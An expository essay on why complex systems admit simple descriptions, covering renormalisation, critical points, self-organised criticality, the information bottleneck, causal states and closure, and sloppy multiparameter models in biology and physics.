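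In an infinite magnet at this temperature, the magnetisation would be 0.828 in one direction or the other. The simulated magnets, with 8 to 262,144 spins, get closer to this value as their size increases. With 125 spins, the magnetisation reversed only once in the first 10,000 rounds, though a run of 100,000 rounds contained several reversals. With 262,144 spins, reversals were too rare to simulate on the available computers. Hüttemann and colleagues conclude that a magnet of about 10^23 spins would keep its direction for far longer than the age of the universe.

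They also tracked a group of 27 spins inside the largest magnet. The group's magnetisation fluctuated much more than the whole magnet's, and they note that such a group gets no steadier as the magnet around it grows. The stability comes from averaging over many spins, so an observer who could see only 27 would not find it.

The simulation used a single temperature, so it doesn't show how averaging performs near the critical point, but this can be calculated from the critical exponents. Widening a cubic magnet from 16 to 64 spins per side reduces the fluctuations of its magnetisation by a factor of about eight far from the critical point, but only by a factor of about two at the critical point.

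Hüttemann and colleagues extend their argument to interacting parts using the same renormalisation flow as Batterman, but they rely on the fixed points away from criticality, where large blocks are independent. These fixed points also attract many different systems, so they make microscopic details matter less. Hüttemann and colleagues therefore disagree with Batterman about which kind of fixed point is the better model for the rest of science.

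The fixed points away from criticality are the better model of why a system has steady macrovariables at all, but the system's properties there depend more on the particular material. Hüttemann and colleagues acknowledge that the so-called irrelevant parameters affect the thermodynamic properties of any system that isn't exactly at its critical point. Averaging explains why a piece of cold iron has a definite magnetisation, but we still have to measure its value or calculate it from the details of iron. Batterman's account better explains why the same quantitative law recurs in different materials.

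### How close is close enough?

A critical point requires exact settings of two controls, and a system chosen at random is unlikely to have them. Experimenters have even worked in zero gravity, because on Earth the pressure is higher at the bottom of a sample than at the top. If the benefits of criticality existed only at the exact point, they would do little to explain why so much of the world has simple laws.

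The benefits fade gradually, however. In three-dimensional systems of the Ising class, the correlation length grows as the −0.63 power of the relative distance from the critical temperature. For water, the exponents from the previous section give these rough values:

| Distance from the critical temperature | Correlation length, in molecular spacings | Slowest irrelevant parameter at that scale |
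|---|---|---|
| 1% (6.5 K) | 18 | 9% of its original size |
| 0.1% (0.65 K) | 78 | 3% |
| 0.01% (0.065 K) | 330 | 0.8% |

Water 0.65 K from its critical temperature thus already follows the universal law fairly closely, and its averages are very steady. If the molecular spacing is about 0.3 nanometres, the correlation length is about 23 nanometres, so a one-centimetre cube of water contains almost 10^17 nearly independent blocks of that width. The cube's average density therefore fluctuates by only a few parts in a billion, give or take a constant factor.

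A sample can therefore have both few state variables and few parameters if it is much wider than its correlation length and the correlation length is much greater than the distance between molecules. The first condition allows Hüttemann and colleagues' averaging to work, and the second allows Batterman's universality. Guggenheim's data came from fluids that met both conditions, since a single density for the liquid and another for the vapour would have meant little at the exact critical point. A system needs a very wide range of scales to meet both conditions.

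No finite system can be exactly critical. Hüttemann and colleagues point out that the inverse of a system's width is a relevant parameter, because each rescaling step increases it. Batterman concluded that explanations of universality need an infinite idealisation, although he agrees that they also cover large finite systems near the critical point. In *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, Saatsi and Reutlinger (2018) grant for the sake of argument that the fixed points are indispensable, but they regard them as instruments of explanation with no counterpart in the material. They also discuss Tarun Menon and Craig Callender's reply that the theory of finite systems shows why a large sample behaves almost as if it were infinite. The correlation length in a centimetre of water supports this reply, because it reaches the width of the sample only when the temperature is within about one part in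 10^12 of its critical value.

### Self-organised criticality

In 1987, Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed that some systems might reach a critical state without anyone adjusting them, which they called self-organised criticality. They wanted to explain why fractals, patterns that look similar at every magnification, are so common in nature. Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues (2015), in *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality*, counted more than 6,600 citations of the idea, in fields from seismology and ecology to neuroscience.

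The standard example is a model of a sandpile. In its two-dimensional version, every site on a square grid has a number that represents the local slope. Adding sand raises the slope at a random site. When a slope exceeds 3, the site topples, which lowers its slope by 4 and raises each of its four neighbours' slopes by 1. If a neighbour was already at 3, it topples too, and the avalanche continues until no slope exceeds 3. Units of slope that cross the edge of the grid disappear.

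The average slope plays the role of temperature in a magnet, but the pile adjusts it without outside help. When the average is low, avalanches are small and little sand reaches the edge, so newly added sand raises the average. When it is high, avalanches are large and carry a lot of sand over the edge, which lowers the average. In a large pile, the average stays close to the value where these effects balance. Watkins and colleagues describe this feedback as a suggested mechanism. They warn that the reverse explanation, that small avalanches cause a high average and large ones a low average, is equally convincing, and that simulations have revealed further subtleties.

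The model does need one special condition, slow driving, which means that new sand arrives only after the last avalanche has ended. This is much easier to arrange than an exact temperature. Strain along a geological fault, for example, builds up over decades or centuries, and an earthquake releases it within minutes.

The evidence that some natural systems tune themselves to a phase transition is weak. Watkins and colleagues, several of whom have worked on self-organised criticality for years, write that only computer models have confirmed this core claim of the theory. They found no "unambiguous, unquestioned evidence" for it elsewhere, although they think research is getting closer. They reject the broader claims that self-organised criticality causes all fractals or all power laws. Solar flares and auroras release energy in bursts of many sizes, and researchers have tested whether those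 sizes follow power laws. But many unrelated processes also produce power laws, so a power law alone doesn't show that a system is critical.

Even some of the models have proved less simple than they first seemed. One is the forest-fire model, among the best-known examples after the sandpile. It is the subject of *Broken scaling in the forest-fire model*, a 2002 paper by Gunnar Pruessner and Henrik Jensen that *The Emergence of Weak Criticality in SOC systems* (2018) cites. Benoit Mandelbrot doubted the analogy itself. In a 1998 interview he said that a magnet has a temperature, which may or may not be at its critical value, but that prices and turbulence have no such parameter. To say that they tune themselves, one has to assume both that a control parameter exists and that it settles at its critical value.

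If self-organised criticality turned out to be common, more kinds of systems would have universal statistics, but their individual histories would be harder to predict. Bak welcomed this consequence and thought the same theory might explain why history is full of dramatic upheavals that nobody can foresee.

The theory was also meant to explain 1/f noise, fluctuation in which slow changes are stronger than fast ones. Watkins and colleagues note that physicists usually take it as a sign of correlations in time so strong that the future depends on the system's entire history. Such a variable is very far from closed. In the sandpile, the present slopes and the place where the next sand lands determine the next avalanche exactly, but there are as many slopes as sites.

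## Can the right variables be found without knowing the physics?

To detect the order in an antiferromagnet, a physicist has to know or guess that up and down spins alternate. Researchers have tried to replace such guesses with calculations. One approach is to find the features of a block of the system that carry information about its distant surroundings. Another is to find variables whose current values predict their future values.

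### The information bottleneck

A sufficient statistic keeps everything that the data say about a target, but it can be almost as long as the data. It may be worth losing a little information to get a much shorter summary. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek turned this trade-off into an optimisation problem called the information bottleneck. If X is the data, Y the target and Z the summary, the problem is to find the rule for computing Z from X that minimises

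I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term, a penalty for length, is the number of bits the summary keeps about the data. The second term rewards the bits it keeps about the target, and β sets how heavily those bits are weighted. This β is unrelated to the critical exponent of the same name. For example, if X is a recording of a speech and Y is its transcript, a good summary would keep whatever distinguishes one word from another and drop the pitch of the speaker's voice. The rule can include randomness, so a summary can keep a fraction of a bit.

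If β is 1 or less, no summary scores better than an empty one. The summary Z depends on Y only through X, so it can't contain more information about Y than about X, and each bit of length is offset by at most β bits. As β increases, features of the data enter the summary one at a time.

This is easiest to see when all the variables follow bell curves, a case with an exact solution. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (Kline and Palmer, 2021) compares this case with renormalisation. A feature whose correlation with the target is ρ enters the summary when β exceeds 1/ρ², which is about 1.2 for a correlation of 0.9, 4 for 0.5 and 100 for 0.1.

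Kline and Palmer show that these summaries can be built up in steps, like a renormalisation flow. Compressing the data with β = 3, then compressing the result with β = 3 again, gives an optimal summary of the original data for β = 1.8. The values of β/(β − 1) for successive steps multiply, so two compressions with a value of 1.5 each have a combined value of 2.25. This quantity therefore behaves like the factor by which a renormalisation step rescales lengths, although the calculation doesn't involve length.

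### Distant surroundings as the target

To connect the bottleneck with the relevant parameters of a magnet, we have to choose a suitable target. Let X be a block of spins and let the target Y be distant spins, with a buffer between them that belongs to neither. Without the buffer, the summary of X would keep many details that affect only the block's immediate neighbours.

Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, proved that, under certain conditions, the best short summary of the block is its most relevant feature in the sense of renormalisation. Their result is about operators, the field theorist's term for local quantities such as the spin or the energy at a point. At a critical point, the correlations of an operator fall with distance as r^(−2Δ), where Δ is its scaling dimension. In the two-dimensional Ising model, Δ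 is 1/8 for the spin and 1 for the energy, which gives the powers −1/4 and −2 from the previous section. In two dimensions the renormalisation exponent y is 2 − Δ, so the operator with the lowest scaling dimension is the most relevant.

Gordon and colleagues consider a lattice wrapped around a very long cylinder. The block, the buffer and the environment are successive sections of the cylinder. If the buffer is long, the probability of a configuration v of the block, given a configuration e of the environment, is approximately

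P(v|e) = P(v) × (1 + ε r_v r_e).

r_v is a score computed from the edge of the block nearest to the environment, and r_e is a similar score for the facing edge of the environment. Both have mean zero and variance one, and ε is the correlation between them. In the Ising model, the score measures the magnetisation of the edge. Other features of the block appear only in smaller terms that the formula omits, so the best short summary depends on the block only through r_v.

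The magnetisation is chosen over the energy because the correlation across the buffer is e^(−2πΔB/L), where B is the buffer's length and L is the cylinder's circumference. When B = L, the correlation is 0.46 for the magnetisation and 0.002 for the energy. Doubling B reduces these to 0.21 and less than 0.00001.

As in the case of bell curves, the summary stays empty until β reaches 1/ε², which is about 4.8 for the shorter buffer. What happens next resembles a phase transition. Suppose that the score is +1 or −1 with equal probability, that the summary is a single up-or-down variable, and that ε is small. Let m be the average score of the blocks that the summary labels "up". The condition for the best summary then becomes

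m = tanh(βε²m),

which is the mean-field equation for a magnet, with βε² in place of Tc/T. Below the threshold the only solution is m = 0, and the label is random. When β is twice its threshold value, m is about 0.96, so the label matches the sign of the score 98% of the time.

The proof assumes that interactions have a finite range and that the system is at a critical point described by a conformal field theory, with a single most relevant operator. It also assumes that the cylinder is wide and that the buffer is much longer than the circumference. Gordon and colleagues derive the explicit solution only for values of β just above the first threshold, so it identifies only the first feature to enter the summary. They checked it numerically on a critical Ising model and found excellent agreement, but their cylinder was only three spins around, so the check is a better test of the algebra than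 of the claim about large systems.

### Learning a summary from samples

In 2018 Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel introduced an algorithm that applies this idea by maximising what they called real-space mutual information. *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. The user supplies sample configurations of the system and chooses the number and type of variables that will replace each block. A neural network computes these variables, and the algorithm trains the network to maximise the information they share with the environment beyond the buffer. The trained network then coarse-grains all the samples, and the user can repeat the procedure on the result. This amounts to a bottleneck with a very large β and a fixed limit on the size of the summary.

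Coarse-graining usually creates new kinds of coupling, which makes renormalisation hard to carry out. Lenggenhager and colleagues prove that coarse-graining does not lengthen the range of the interactions if the new variables keep all the information that each block has about its environment. If only neighbouring blocks interacted before, only neighbouring variables interact afterwards.

Such perfect variables may not exist once their number and type are fixed. In an Ising chain, for example, a block's leftmost spin contains all the information the block has about distant spins on its left, and its rightmost spin does the same for the right. A single new spin cannot copy both. Decimation copies one spin and loses some of the information about the other side, yet it creates no new kinds of coupling in the chain. Keeping all the information is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a simple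 theory. Lenggenhager and colleagues also found that, among imperfect rules for the chain, those that keep more information produce smaller unwanted couplings.

*Statistical physics through the lens of real-space mutual information* (Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues, 2021) developed a faster version and tested it on a model of dimers, rods that each cover two neighbouring sites of a square lattice. Every site belongs to exactly one dimer, and neighbouring dimers have less energy when they are parallel. At low temperature the dimers line up in columns in one of four ways. This order disappears above a temperature of about 0.65, in units of the interaction energy, but correlations still fall only as a power of distance, so the system is critical at every temperature above the transition.

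The algorithm received simulated configurations at many temperatures and had to summarise each block with two binary variables. It recovered the main features of the model:

- Below the transition, the two variables shared two bits with the distant surroundings, exactly enough to identify which of the four arrangements the dimers were in.
- One of the learned variables was an order parameter that earlier researchers had identified in their own studies of the model.
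- Above the transition, the shared information fell as a power of the buffer's width, which is a sign of criticality.
- At high temperature, the variables measured a quantity that behaves like an electric field. The rule that each site belongs to exactly one dimer plays the role of Gauss's law.

The correlations of one pair of learned variables gave a scaling dimension of 1.00037, compared with a theoretical value of 1.

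This is impressive because the electric field looks nothing like the individual dimers. But the algorithm also found an apparent second kind of order that appears only in finite samples. And Gökmen and colleagues used the model's known field theory to work out what the learned variables measured. Someone studying an unfamiliar system would also get a set of weights for each block, but would have to interpret them without such a theory. The group also reports that the algorithm located a phase transition in a nonequilibrium model of particles that clump together and break apart, though no proof yet covers such systems.

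### Causal states

The target can also be distant in time instead of space. Kline and Palmer point out that if X is the present state of a stationary Gaussian process and Y is its future, the most relevant features are the ones that change most slowly. In this case, the bottleneck selects the same kind of variable as Haken's slaving principle.

Computational mechanics, which James Crutchfield and his colleagues have developed since 1989, also takes the future as its target. Its summaries keep all the predictive information and discard everything else, rather than trading accuracy for length. Shalizi and Moore explain that two histories of a process belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. An observer who knows the causal state therefore doesn't need the history to predict the future. These states are the unique coarsest description that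 results from Shalizi and Moore's procedure for restoring closure.

Suppose someone repeatedly tosses a fair coin and writes 0 for heads and 11 for tails. An observer who sees only the digits wants to predict the next one. If the number of 1s since the last 0 is even, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is odd, the next digit must be 1. The process therefore has two causal states. It is in the first two thirds of the time, so specifying the state takes 0.92 bits on average. Two states are enough even though the process has a long memory. No fixed number of recent digits is always enough to determine the state, because after a long run of 1s the observer has to count back to the last 0.

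Brownian motion, the random jitter of a particle in a fluid, has infinitely many causal states. In its simplest model, the particle's next position follows a bell curve centred on its present one, so each position leads to a different forecast and is a separate causal state. But if the particle moves along a line, a single number specifies its position. A process with infinitely many causal states can therefore still be low-dimensional.

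Causal states can also show that a description is too detailed. Shalizi and Moore consider an observer who records the average direction of a liquid crystal's molecules as an arrow, without knowing that the two ends of each molecule are equivalent. Opposite arrows lead to identical forecasts, so they belong to the same causal state. Merging them produces a line without an arrowhead, which is the order parameter.

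### Three kinds of closure

Rosas and colleagues use causal states to compare a microscopic process X with a macroscopic process Z computed from it. They define three kinds of closure. The first, informational closure, holds when knowing X does not improve predictions of Z's future made from Z alone.

Histories of X can be grouped by what they predict about the future of Z, and so can histories of Z. Z is causally closed if the two sets of groups match one to one. Someone who wants to control the future of Z then only needs to set Z and can ignore the details of X. Rosas and colleagues prove that causal and informational closure are equivalent. They add that the word "causal" is fully justified only if X describes the whole system. If X omits something, the groups may reflect correlations that an intervention would break.

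Z is computationally closed if merging causal states of X produces the causal states of Z. One can then get the theory of Z by simplifying the theory of X, as in a renormalisation step. When Z is computed from the present microstate, informational closure implies computational closure, but not vice versa.

Causal states also help identify summaries that are closed but useless. The summary made of pure noise has only one causal state, so Rosas and colleagues class it with the summary that lumps all microstates together. It is less clear how closure relates to emergence. McKenzie does not see how these conditions relate to novelty, another common way to define emergence.

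### Where closure is exact

The Ehrenfest model of a gas has n molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the left chamber, z falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. Neither probability depends on which molecules are where, so z is exactly closed. With 40 molecules, 41 values of z replace about 10^12 microstates.

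The closure depends on the molecules being interchangeable. If half of them moved more easily than the others, a forecast would need one count for each kind. If every molecule moved at a different rate, forecasting would require tracking all n of them.

Rosas and colleagues also present the energy of an Ising model as a closed variable, but they assume that exchanging any two spins leaves the energy unchanged. This is true if every spin interacts equally with every other, as in mean-field theory, but not in the usual model, where only neighbours interact. For example, a ring of eight spins has the same energy with one down spin as with four consecutive down spins, because in both cases there are two places where neighbours differ. Flipping the single down spin lowers the energy, but no single flip lowers it when there are four. The present energy is therefore not enough to predict the future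 energy.

A similar assumption underlies their example of a random walk on a network made of communities. The walker's current community forms a closed description because all links within communities have one strength and all links between them have another. The size of that community is a still coarser description, and it is also closed. In the earlier network of two groups of ten nodes joined by a single link, closure is only approximate. A walker at either end of that link has a 1 in 10 chance of crossing on its next step, while a walker anywhere else cannot cross on its next step. But the walker moves around its group quickly, so after a few steps its chance of crossing on the next step settles near 1 in 91, wherever in the group it started.

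The most striking example is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which each neuron is on or off. The connections between neurons store a number of patterns. When the network starts near one of these patterns, it tends to settle into it. Rosas and colleagues measure how closely the current state of the network resembles each stored pattern and show that these similarities are closed. Each neuron receives an input that depends only on the similarities:

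input to neuron j = sum over the patterns of (neuron j's value in the pattern × the current similarity to that pattern).

A network with 1,000 neurons and five stored patterns thus has a closed description with five variables. The neurons are not interchangeable, since each has its own value in every pattern. The description is short because the connections were built from only five patterns, and each added pattern makes it longer.

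These examples show that exact closure can come from symmetry or from connections with a simple structure. It can save a great deal of work. Rosas and colleagues describe models of refugee movements in which, under certain conditions, a simulation can track the number of people at each location instead of every individual, without losing accuracy. Real systems rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, so the size of the error matters more than whether closure is perfect.

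### Choosing the target and the data

All of these methods still require choosing a target. Kline and Palmer illustrate how much this choice matters with a fluctuating field that responds to a random external source, which they take as the target. If the source is equally strong at all wavelengths, the summary keeps the long waves, as renormalisation usually does. If the source is strong enough at short wavelengths, the summary discards the long waves first. Kline and Palmer regard the freedom to choose a target other than distance as an advantage for systems like the brain, where distant regions are directly connected. But this freedom also means that information theory alone doesn't determine which features matter.

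Someone also has to choose the initial variables. A method that receives only the positions of particles cannot find a variable that depends on their electric charges unless the charges affect how the particles move. The real-space algorithm needs information about which parts are close together to separate the block from its surroundings.

Checking every possible summary is impractical even for tiny systems. Five microstates can be sorted into groups in 52 ways, ten in 115,975, and twenty in about 52 trillion. A row of five spins already has 32 microstates.

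Even for a single summary, mutual information is hard to estimate. The simplest method counts how often each pair of configurations occurs, but chance coincidences inflate the estimate. For two completely independent blocks of five spins, 10,000 samples would typically give an estimate of about 0.07 bits, although the true value is zero. Neural networks work better for large blocks, but the estimates that Gökmen and colleagues use are lower bounds, which become accurate only if training succeeds. Rosas and colleagues likewise warn that estimating the causal states of large systems from data is not straightforward.

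Better estimates would not guarantee a short summary, because even a perfectly predictable process can need a very long one. For example, after hearing one full turn of a tape loop that holds 10,000 random bits, a listener can predict every later bit, but only by remembering all 10,000. The causal states exist and are unique, but specifying one takes 10,000 bits.

Spin glasses are a physical example. Shalizi and Moore note that these magnets respond differently to disturbances on an enormous range of timescales, so their behavior depends heavily on their history. One can remove this dependence by tracking the probability that the magnet is in each of its many long-lasting arrangements. Physicists who use this description speak of a "macroscopic number of macroscopic degrees of freedom".

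## Why do models with many parameters often behave as if they had few?

A theory's parameters can be redundant in much the same way as a system's variables. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall et al., 2007) describes how Kevin Brown and his colleagues fitted a 48-parameter model of a signalling network in rat cells to 68 measurements. The fit left every parameter uncertain by a factor of more than 50. Yet the model made precise predictions about how the cells would respond to interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them. Physicists call such a model sloppy because its predictions depend strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on the rest.

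### Two isotopes in one sample

Suppose a sample contains one unit each of two radioactive isotopes, which decay at rates a and b. An instrument measures the total amount left,

y = e^(−at) + e^(−bt),

at times 1, 2 and 3, with a typical error of 0.01. Three pairs of rates give these values:

| Rates a and b | y at t = 1 | y at t = 2 | y at t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.736 | 0.271 | 0.100 |
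| 1.1 and 1.1 | 0.666 | 0.222 | 0.074 |
| 1.1 and 0.9 | 0.739 | 0.276 | 0.104 |

Raising both rates by 0.1 changes the first value by seven times the measurement error. Raising one rate and lowering the other changes each value by only about half the error or less. The measurements therefore determine the sum of the rates well but their difference poorly. Swapping the two isotopes leaves y unchanged, so a small difference between the rates affects y only through its square. Halving the difference reduces its effect to a quarter.

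The Fisher information matrix measures how far predictions move when parameters move. For measurements with independent errors of size σ, its entries are

gᵢⱼ = sum over the measurements of (∂y/∂θᵢ)(∂y/∂θⱼ)/σ²,

where θᵢ and θⱼ are two of the parameters. If the parameters change by small amounts δθ, the sum of all the terms gᵢⱼ δθᵢ δθⱼ is the squared change in the predictions, in units of the measurement error. A more general formula covers models that predict probabilities, such as the Ising model. There the matrix measures how easily data could distinguish one set of parameters from another.

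For rates of 1.1 and 0.9, the diagonal entries are 0.172/σ² and 0.315/σ², and both off-diagonal entries are 0.231/σ². The eigenvectors of this matrix are combinations of the rates that a fit determines independently. The stiff direction, in which both rates rise or fall together, has an eigenvalue of 0.485/σ². The sloppy direction, in which one rate rises as the other falls, has an eigenvalue of 0.002/σ².

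The uncertainty along each direction is one over the square root of its eigenvalue. With σ = 0.01, it is about 0.014 in the stiff direction and 0.23 in the sloppy one. The true rates differ by only 0.2, so we can't tell from the measurements that they differ. This has little effect on predictions. At t = 1.5, the model predicts 0.446 with rates of 1 and 1, and 0.451 with rates of 1.1 and 0.9.

### Seventeen models of living cells

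Gutenkunst and colleagues examined Brown's model and 16 others from the literature to find out whether Brown's was unusual. The models described processes such as daily rhythms, metabolism and signalling, and had from about ten to more than 200 parameters. For each model, they calculated how much every molecule's concentration over time would change if the parameters moved away from their published values. They used relative changes in the parameters because the parameters had different units.

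All 17 models were sloppy. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the sloppiest combination of parameters could change more than a thousand times as much as the stiffest and have the same effect on the predictions.

The eigenvalues were also spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap between important and unimportant combinations. How many combinations matter therefore depends on the precision of the data. For example, if each eigenvalue is a tenth of the one before, reducing the measurement error tenfold multiplies them all by 100 and makes two more combinations measurable.

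Fitting all of a model's parameters at once can constrain its predictions better than measuring each one directly. Gutenkunst and colleagues compared the two approaches on one prediction of Brown's model, which involved 24 of the 48 parameters. To match the precision of the original fit, an experimenter would have to measure all 24 to within about 25%. Leaving a single reaction rate uncertain by a factor of 1,000 made the prediction nearly useless, even though every parameter was now better known than after the original fit. The same was true of about 18 of the 24 parameters. The stiff combinations involve many parameters at once, and a fit to the behaviour of the whole network constrains them directly.

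### How coarse observation produces sloppiness

*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) looked for the same pattern in two physical models whose simple descriptions were already well understood. In the first, particles hop along a row of sites. At each time step a particle stays where it is or moves up to three sites in either direction, so the model has seven parameters, one for each possibility. All the particles start at one site, and an observer later measures how many are at each site.

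After one step, the numbers at the seven sites directly reveal the seven parameters. The eigenvalues are all equal, and the model is not sloppy. After many steps, the eigenvalues spread apart. The formula that Machta and colleagues derive for late times gives the following pattern:

| What the combination of parameters controls | Fisher information | Effect of waiting 100 times as long |
|---|---|---|
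| Creation or loss of particles | t^(3/2) | multiplied by 1,000 |
| Average drift | t^(1/2) | multiplied by 10 |
| Rate of spreading (diffusion constant) | t^(−1/2) | divided by 10 |
| Lopsidedness of the distribution | t^(−3/2) | divided by 1,000 |
| Weight of its tails | t^(−5/2) | divided by 100,000 |

The first three combinations are the three constants of the diffusion equation, which physicists use to describe how substances such as smoke and dissolved sugar spread. Lopsidedness and tails fade for the same reason as in the central limit theorem. Drift and particle creation can both be zero, but random hopping always spreads particles out. The diffusion constant therefore always outweighs the later terms, so the equation can omit them.

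The second model was a two-dimensional Ising magnet of 64 by 64 spins at its critical point. Its 13 parameters were the magnetic field and a set of couplings between nearby spins. When an observer could see every spin, two eigenvalues were large. One belonged to the field, and the other to the combination of couplings that sets the distance from the critical temperature. The remaining 11 eigenvalues were close together, so this model was not sloppy either.

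Machta and colleagues then hid half of the spins in a checkerboard pattern, hid half of the remainder, and so on. At each stage they calculated how much information the visible spins carried about the original 13 parameters. The two large eigenvalues hardly changed, but the others shrank at rates set by their renormalisation exponents. Each step multiplies the information about a parameter with exponent y by (√2)^(2y−2). For y = −2 this factor is 1/8, so after four steps only about 1/4,000 of the information remains, although one spin in 16 is still visible.

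Raju, Machta and Sethna (2018), in *Information loss under coarse-graining*, explain this result analytically. They show that under coarse-graining, information about relevant parameters stays constant while information about irrelevant ones decreases. Relevant parameters grow in the usual account of renormalisation, but the information about them can't grow, because discarding observations never adds information.

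Their simplest example is a record of one particle's position at regular intervals. Suppose that the record has 10,000 steps and an observer keeps only every hundredth position. The best estimate of the drift depends on the first and last positions, which are still there, so no information about drift is lost. Information about the rate of spreading falls to a hundredth, because there are now 100 jumps to compare instead of 10,000. For lopsidedness it falls to a ten-thousandth. (In Machta and colleagues' hopping model, information about drift grows because the experiment itself gets longer.)

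Information about relevant parameters does not always survive coarse observation. Near a critical point, it survives only while the spacing between visible spins is well below the correlation length. Machta and colleagues also show that information about a relevant parameter is lost if the parameter's exponent is less than half the number of dimensions. The exponents of both relevant parameters of the Ising model are at or above this threshold in two and three dimensions. Raju and colleagues suggest using the survival of information under coarse observation to identify relevant parameters, even in systems for which nobody has worked out a renormalisation flow.

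### The ribbon of possible predictions

The matrix describes only small changes in the parameters. To see the effect of large ones, we can treat the three isotope measurements as coordinates, so that each pair of rates becomes a point in three-dimensional space. The points for all possible pairs form a curved surface, which Quinn, Abbott and colleagues call the model manifold (*Information geometry of multiparameter models*, 2021).

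The rates can be arbitrarily large, but the surface is finite because y always lies between 0 and 2. It has three edges, and each edge is a model with one parameter instead of two. On one edge, the two rates are equal. On another, one rate is zero, so that isotope never decays. On the third, one rate is infinite, so that isotope has vanished before the first measurement.

Models with more parameters have manifolds with more dimensions, and these tend to be shaped like ribbons: much longer than they are wide, much wider than they are thick, and so on through ever thinner dimensions. Quinn and colleagues trace this shape to smoothness. Suppose that a model's predictions are curves of the form

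y(t) = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + …,

where every coefficient is between −1 and 1 and t is between −0.5 and 0.5. Changing a₀ by 1 moves the whole curve by 1. Changing a₁ by 1 moves it by at most 0.5, and changing a₂ by at most 0.25. All the terms after the first ten add up to less than 0.002. Ten numbers thus fix the curve to within 0.002, even if the model has a thousand parameters.

The rigorous version of this argument covers models fit by least squares whose predictions vary smoothly with time or another experimental setting. Unlike Haken's slaving principle, it doesn't require a gap between fast and slow processes. When Gutenkunst and colleagues set all the concentrations and rate constants in Brown's model to one, its eigenvalues still spanned a factor of about 100,000.

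The manifold boundary approximation method also uses the edges to simplify a model. It starts at the best fit and follows the sloppiest direction until it reaches an edge. The researcher checks which parameters have become extreme there, rewrites the model without the combination that no longer matters, fits it again and repeats. For isotopes with rates of 1.1 and 0.9, the nearby edge is where the rates are equal, and y = 2e^(−at) is accurate to within about half the measurement error. For rates of 1 and 20, it is where the second isotope has already vanished.

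Quinn and colleagues point out that the simpler model can be adequate even if the true parameters are far from the extreme, provided the difference is too small to detect in the data. They also acknowledge that some useful simplifications are not at an edge. A coupling between spins can be positive or negative, so setting it to zero gives a point in the middle of the manifold. The ordinary Ising model, in which only nearest neighbours interact, is such a point within Machta and colleagues' 13-parameter family.

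*Bayesian Renormalization* (Berman, Klinger and Stapleton, 2023) describes another method, meant for systems where distance has no physical meaning. Accumulating data rules out more and more models, and Bayesian renormalisation runs this process backwards. Discarding data makes models indistinguishable again, beginning with those that differ only in sloppy directions, so Fisher information replaces length as the measure of scale.

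Berman and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a small neural network that compresses images of handwritten digits from 784 pixels to 20 numbers and then reconstructs them. The compressing half had 15,680 weights. They removed those with the least Fisher information and report that the network remained effective after losing more than half of them. This simple version scores each weight separately, so it can miss redundant combinations. In the example of the two isotopes, it would keep both rates, because changing either one alone changes y.

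### Is sloppiness a property of the system?

The eigenvalues depend on the choice of parameters. Changing a parameter's units changes them, and at any single point, a suitable choice of parameters makes them all equal. Gutenkunst and colleagues reply that the usual parameters of a biological model, such as reaction rates and binding strengths, are the ones that experiments and evolution alter. Quinn and colleagues give a more general answer by measuring the widths of the manifold, the set of possible predictions, which is the same for any choice of parameters. They found that the widths of many models also range over several orders of magnitude.

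A more serious difficulty is that the spread of eigenvalues depends on the choice of experiments. If a chemist separates the two isotopes and measures each one alone at the same three times, the eigenvalues become 0.172/σ² and 0.315/σ². Their ratio falls from about 250 to less than 2, although the isotopes haven't changed. Machta and colleagues concede that no hierarchy should appear when experiments measure one parameter at a time. Quinn and colleagues report that other researchers used optimal experimental design to show that a rather large number of well-chosen experiments could, in principle, determine every parameter of Brown's model.

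Defenders of sloppy models reply that such experiments may not be worth the effort. Predicting the whole network from separately measured parts requires measuring nearly all of them. Quinn and colleagues add that most biological models are approximations, so detailed experiments might mainly expose flaws in the models that don't affect the behaviour of interest.

This is a good defence of fitting models to collective behaviour, but it implies that a model is sloppy only for a particular set of observations. Sloppiness also does not guarantee that only a few parameters matter in practice. The standard model of cosmology is sloppy in its predictions for the cosmic microwave background, but the measurements are so precise that they determine all of its parameters.

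### Fewer parameters, same number of variables

A model with few stiff parameters can still have a very large state, as the critical Ising magnet does. The diffusion equation, for example, replaces the seven hopping parameters with three, but its state is still the density of particles at every point.

In some models, removing parameters also removes variables. Engineers often simplify a linear control system by discarding the internal variables that barely respond to its inputs and barely affect its outputs. When Quinn and colleagues applied the boundary method to a family of such systems, the sloppy parameters were the ones that governed these variables, and at the edge of the manifold the variables no longer affected the output. This works because each variable has its own parameters. In the Ising model, all the spins share the same few parameters, so removing a parameter never removes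 a spin.

In *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning*, Freeborn (2024) argues that the boundary method is akin to a special case of manifold learning, since both exploit regularities that make a longer description redundant. Manifold learning is a family of algorithms that look for a low-dimensional surface near a cloud of high-dimensional data points. For example, points scattered along a rolled-up sheet have three coordinates, but two are enough once the algorithm has unrolled it. Freeborn also notes an important difference, that manifold learning shortens the description of the data while the boundary method shortens the list of parameters. Success at one therefore doesn't ensure success at the other.

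### Does sloppiness explain why the world is understandable?

Machta and colleagues argue that the same hierarchy of parameters explains both the simple large-scale theories of physics and the success of complicated models in other fields. According to Freeborn, proponents also argue that sloppiness helps explain the success of science as a whole.

Sloppiness explains how scientists can make good predictions without knowing most details. Gutenkunst and colleagues suggest that biologists often succeed by guessing most of a model's parameters and then adjusting a few, because one adjustment for each stiff combination of parameters is enough. But the same insensitivity to details allows wrong models to fit. For instance, a model with one chemical pathway may reproduce the behaviour of a cell that has two in parallel. Stiff combinations also tend to mix many parameters, so even a researcher who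 has found them may not be able to interpret them.

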